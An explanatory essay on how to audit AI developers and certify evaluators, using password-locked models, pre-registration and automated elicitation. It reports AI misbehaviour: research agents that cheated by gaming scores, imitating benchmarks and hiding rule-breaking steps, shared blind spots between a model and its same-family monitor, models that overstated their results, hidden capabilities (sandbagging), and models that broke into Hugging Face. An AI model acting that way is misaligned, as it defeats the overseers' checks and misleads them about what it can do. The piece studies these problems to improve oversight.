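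Illinois requires an audit of AI developers but is less specific about who can do it, a question CPA Practice Advisor raises in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* Levi and colleagues describe the required competence as including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The wording of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* is looser, calling for "experience employing or contracting with individuals who possess technical expertise", so an accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring specialists.

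An accounting firm might be a sensible choice, because the Illinois audit checks compliance with the law and the developer's internal controls. If a developer's published safety plan promises to test each model for hacking ability, the auditor can confirm that the tests took place, but that wouldn't establish whether the elicitation was done well. Legislators who want the quality of elicitation checked will have to ask for that separately.

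Kalkar and colleagues describe a bill in Congress that would go further by requiring large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Connecticut has started a pilot in which the state can choose up to five verification organisations. All of these schemes will need a better way to test evaluators' competence than checking their degrees.

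### A proficiency test for evaluators

Forensic laboratories take proficiency tests. An organiser sends the laboratory a sample to analyse, such as a pair of fingerprints that may or may not match, and checks its answer against the known result. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar tests for AI evaluators, run by accredited providers under ISO/IEC 17043, the existing international standard for proficiency testing.

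Password-locked models could serve as the samples, since the organiser would know how much ability each one hides. A practical test might work as follows:

1. The organiser prepares several copies of a model that can repair software. Some are password-locked, some are unmodified, and some run in test software with a planted bug. The organiser also includes a similar model that never learned to repair software.
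2. The evaluator gets the weights, a development set of tasks, a token budget and a week for each model, but not the passwords.
3. The evaluator submits an elicitation method, a range that should contain the model's true score 90% of the time, and an explanation of what was holding the model back.
4. The organiser applies the method to a secret test set and compares everything with the truth.

The main result would be the share of hidden performance that the evaluator recovered:

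recovery = (E − L) ÷ (T − L),

where *L* is the locked model's score, *T* its score with the password and *E* its score under the evaluator's method. If *L* is 20%, *T* is 70% and *E* is 55%, the evaluator recovered 70% of what was hidden.

Fine-tuning can teach a skill as well as elicit it, so the test needs a model that never had the skill. Suppose the same method raises that model from 20% to 40%. The method could then have brought the locked model to 40% by teaching alone, and only the 15 points above that are good evidence of elicitation. Replacing *L* with 40% in the formula gives a recovery of 50%.

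The 90% ranges matter at least as much. If a model's true score is 70%, an evaluator who reaches 55% and warns that the true score could be as high as 75% is more useful to a safety team than one who reaches 60% and calls that the limit, because the first evaluator's range contains the true score. The organiser should also penalise evaluators who report hidden abilities in the unmodified models. Otherwise, the safest strategy would be to report hidden abilities in every model.

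The time needed to test evaluators reliably is a serious problem. If evaluators had to find at least four hidden abilities out of five to pass, someone with a 50% chance of finding each one would pass 19% of the time. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, that person would pass less than 1% of the time, and someone with a 90% chance would pass about 96% of the time. But the auditors in the auditing game spent 240 person-hours on five models. At that rate, 20 models would take 960 hours, or nearly six months of one person's work. It would be more practical to test whole organisations than individuals, and to use short exercises for particular skills. For example, an evaluator could spend a day sorting 40 failed transcripts into bugs, bad habits and real limits. The organiser would have planted the causes of some of the failures.

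People may also try harder when they know they are being tested. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work where possible. A developer could do this by occasionally sending an evaluator a locked model in place of the real one. The result would better reflect the evaluator's usual work, but the test would use up some of the few days that evaluators get before a release.

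### What the test would miss

The test would reward skill at undoing password locks. If fine-tuning on one correct demonstration usually works, evaluators will learn to try it first, and their scores will rise even if they get no better at finding abilities hidden in other ways. The organiser would have to keep inventing new ways to hide abilities. Even then, a model that underperforms for its own reasons may not hide its abilities in any of these ways.

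The tasks are also supplied ready-made, so they don't test the judgement needed to design them. An evaluator who can recover all of the hidden coding skill may not know which steps would stop a petty criminal, or whether the answer given for a biology question is wrong. The organiser could add an evaluation report that looks sound but has planted flaws, such as leaked answers or a test that criminals could bypass, and ask the evaluator to find them. This would test some of that judgement, but only for flaws the organiser knows about. No score would show whether the evaluator would publish bad news about a client.

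A certificate would also go out of date. Kalkar and colleagues point to a privacy qualification that professionals renew every two years. Two years is a long time in elicitation, so it makes more sense to retest evaluators when methods change. It also makes more sense to certify them for particular kinds of work. Kalkar and colleagues say that approval to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms shouldn't extend to evaluating cyberattacks.

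Even with these limits, a proficiency test would be much better than judging evaluators by their degrees. It could start as a voluntary exercise, and organisers could publish the results for each method before anyone uses them to decide who may work as an evaluator.

### How much of the craft can someone write down?

Most evaluators now learn by working with experienced people. MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. Many of its empirical research groups used a work test in which applicants assess a hypothetical research direction, and about 394 people took it for the summer 2026 cohort. MATS covers AI safety research generally, so only some fellows become evaluators. This kind of training is hard to expand quickly because each mentor takes barely more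 than one fellow on average, and the mentors could be running evaluations themselves.

Shared software reduces how much mentors have to teach. Inspect, a free toolkit from the AI Security Institute, divides an evaluation into a set of tasks, a method for attempting them and a method for scoring. It also gives the model tools, enforces limits on effort and saves the transcripts. A newcomer can start from working code and avoid many bugs that earlier evaluators had to find for themselves. But Inspect doesn't prevent people from designing a bad evaluation, and someone still has to read the transcripts.

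Written protocols cover planning and reporting. The AI Security Institute's checklist covers both for elicitation, and *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers both for evaluations of all kinds. The PREP-Eval protocol has six phases, from setting goals to reviewing the finished work. At the end of the third phase, before collecting the main data, the evaluators *pre-register* their plan by submitting it to a repository that records the date. They can change the plan later, but must document and explain every change in the final report.

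Elicitation seems a poor fit for pre-registration because evaluators can't list in advance the prompts they will invent after reading the model's failures, but they can commit to the test set, the token budget, the stopping rule and how they will treat suspicious runs. As METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, an evaluator who decides how to treat cheating after seeing the results could reach almost any conclusion. Pre-registration would make a late change to these choices visible.

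Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six examples, including a customer service agent. The examples show that people can use the protocol in varied settings, but not that it makes evaluations more accurate. A team could pre-register the security quiz from the earlier example, follow its plan exactly, and still get an inaccurate evaluation.

Judgement is harder to write down, but Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They interviewed senior specialists about particular AI answers, asking which details the specialists noticed and what would have changed their minds, and turned the recurring patterns into written standards. Other experts used these standards to label a set of answers, and the team then built AI judges to reproduce the labels.

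In a trial on news reporting, two experts agreed fairly well when they applied the standards. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.72 on neutrality and between 0.69 and 0.83 on source quality. The AI judges matched the experts' consensus closely, and did much better on source quality than a model without this preparation. A good deal of expert judgement can therefore be written down. Most of the team works at Forum AI, the company developing this method. Nobody knows yet whether it would work on a task like an unusual software repair.

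Goldfarb and colleagues draw on research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable where the environment is regular and people get long practice with feedback. This suggests that elicitation is easier to teach than deciding when to stop, because people can practise elicitation much more easily. Someone who changes a scaffold learns within hours whether the score rose, but someone who concludes that a model can't do a dangerous task may never learn that they were wrong unless another team later succeeds.

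### Can AI do the elicitation?

The same difference in feedback probably affects which parts AI can take over. The most encouraging result comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked AI agents to train small open models to stop ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever the user believes.

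For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared what they had learned before trying again. For each benchmark, the program calculated

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

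It then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring another.

The agents made progress on all ten problems, and their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method outperformed the researchers' ideas on all seven problems for which they had submitted any. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150.

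The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, as Chen and colleagues recognise. The researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Picking the best of 150 attempts also favours lucky scores. If every method were equally good and the scores had a random error of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high.

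The agents were improving models' behaviour rather than eliciting capabilities, but the work is similar because both involve proposing a change, running it, checking a score and trying again. The result makes it quite plausible that agents could soon do much of the routine work of trying prompts, scaffolds and training settings.

Other studies show possible limits to automation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. This task had a clear score too, so good feedback isn't always enough. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which would be dangerous in an evaluator because readers may take "we tried everything" as reassurance. Two newer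 models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are weak evidence of how often agents fail, but they show that an agent can run every experiment without reaching a conclusion that experts will accept.

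### Can AI judge whether an evaluation is sound?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly by showing models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which one experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements first, and the test kept only judgements they made with strong confidence. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

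Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, found that newer models did no better. Two scored near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, luck could plausibly explain any score within about 10 points of 50%, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the newer models are much stronger in other ways, but there is no sign that they have improved at this skill.

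A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The objection is fair, and a model that could search the literature or run a small experiment might do better. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which proposal would work. Choosing between proposals also differs from checking a finished evaluation. More direct evidence comes from METR, which found that none of the evaluations models designed for it were useful.

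*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The models were better at identifying the directions that researchers pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches, and experts rated their proposals worst on expected success. An AI evaluator with the same weakness might correctly propose checking for sandbagging but choose an experiment that couldn't detect it.

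This may be fixable. *TASTE* had to rely on experts' opinions, but *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) used points in long tasks where an agent had to choose a direction, and labelled the better choice by what happened later. Training on good judgements improved a model's choices on new tasks, and the trained model's advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. So AI judgement can improve quickly where later outcomes show which choice was right. Evaluators could create such outcomes by using locked models and recording which negative findings later proved wrong.

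For now, AI is likely to relieve the shortage of people who run elicitation more than the shortage of people who can check the results. Suppose an evaluator spends 60% of her time on elicitation and 40% on deciding what the results mean. If agents did all of the elicitation, she could complete 2.5 times as many evaluations. But if deciding what the agents' results mean took twice as long, she would complete only 1.25 times as many. Agents that produce hundreds of attempts and exaggerate their findings could easily double the time she needs to check their work.

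### When models evaluate models

When one AI checks another, the two may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both for the research agents and for the monitor that approved the agents' code. They detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and others hid steps that broke the rules. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that monitoring caught, so the true figure could be higher if the agents and the monitor shared a blind spot.

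METR depended on OpenAI for both its evidence and its tool when it investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as those in the attack. METR may have had good reasons to use the model, since a strong model can read far more records than people can.

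Suppose an AI evaluator makes 20 serious mistakes and a second model reviews its work. If the reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, 2 remain. If it comes from the same model family as the evaluator and misses half of them because it reasons in the same way, 10 remain. Readers of the final report would see the same statement in both cases, that a second model checked the work.

Using models from different companies should help, though they may have been trained on much of the same data. It's safer to have some checks that don't depend on any model's output. A program can test whether repaired software works, and people can review a random sample of the runs the AI reviewer passed as well as those it flagged. Organisers can also plant mistakes and count how many the reviewer finds.

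The proficiency test for people would also work for AI evaluators and be much cheaper. An agent could work on 20 locked models at once, and the organiser could repeat the test whenever a new version came out. People would still have to design the hidden abilities and keep them out of the agents' training data, because if agents did this too, there would be no independent answer to mark them against.
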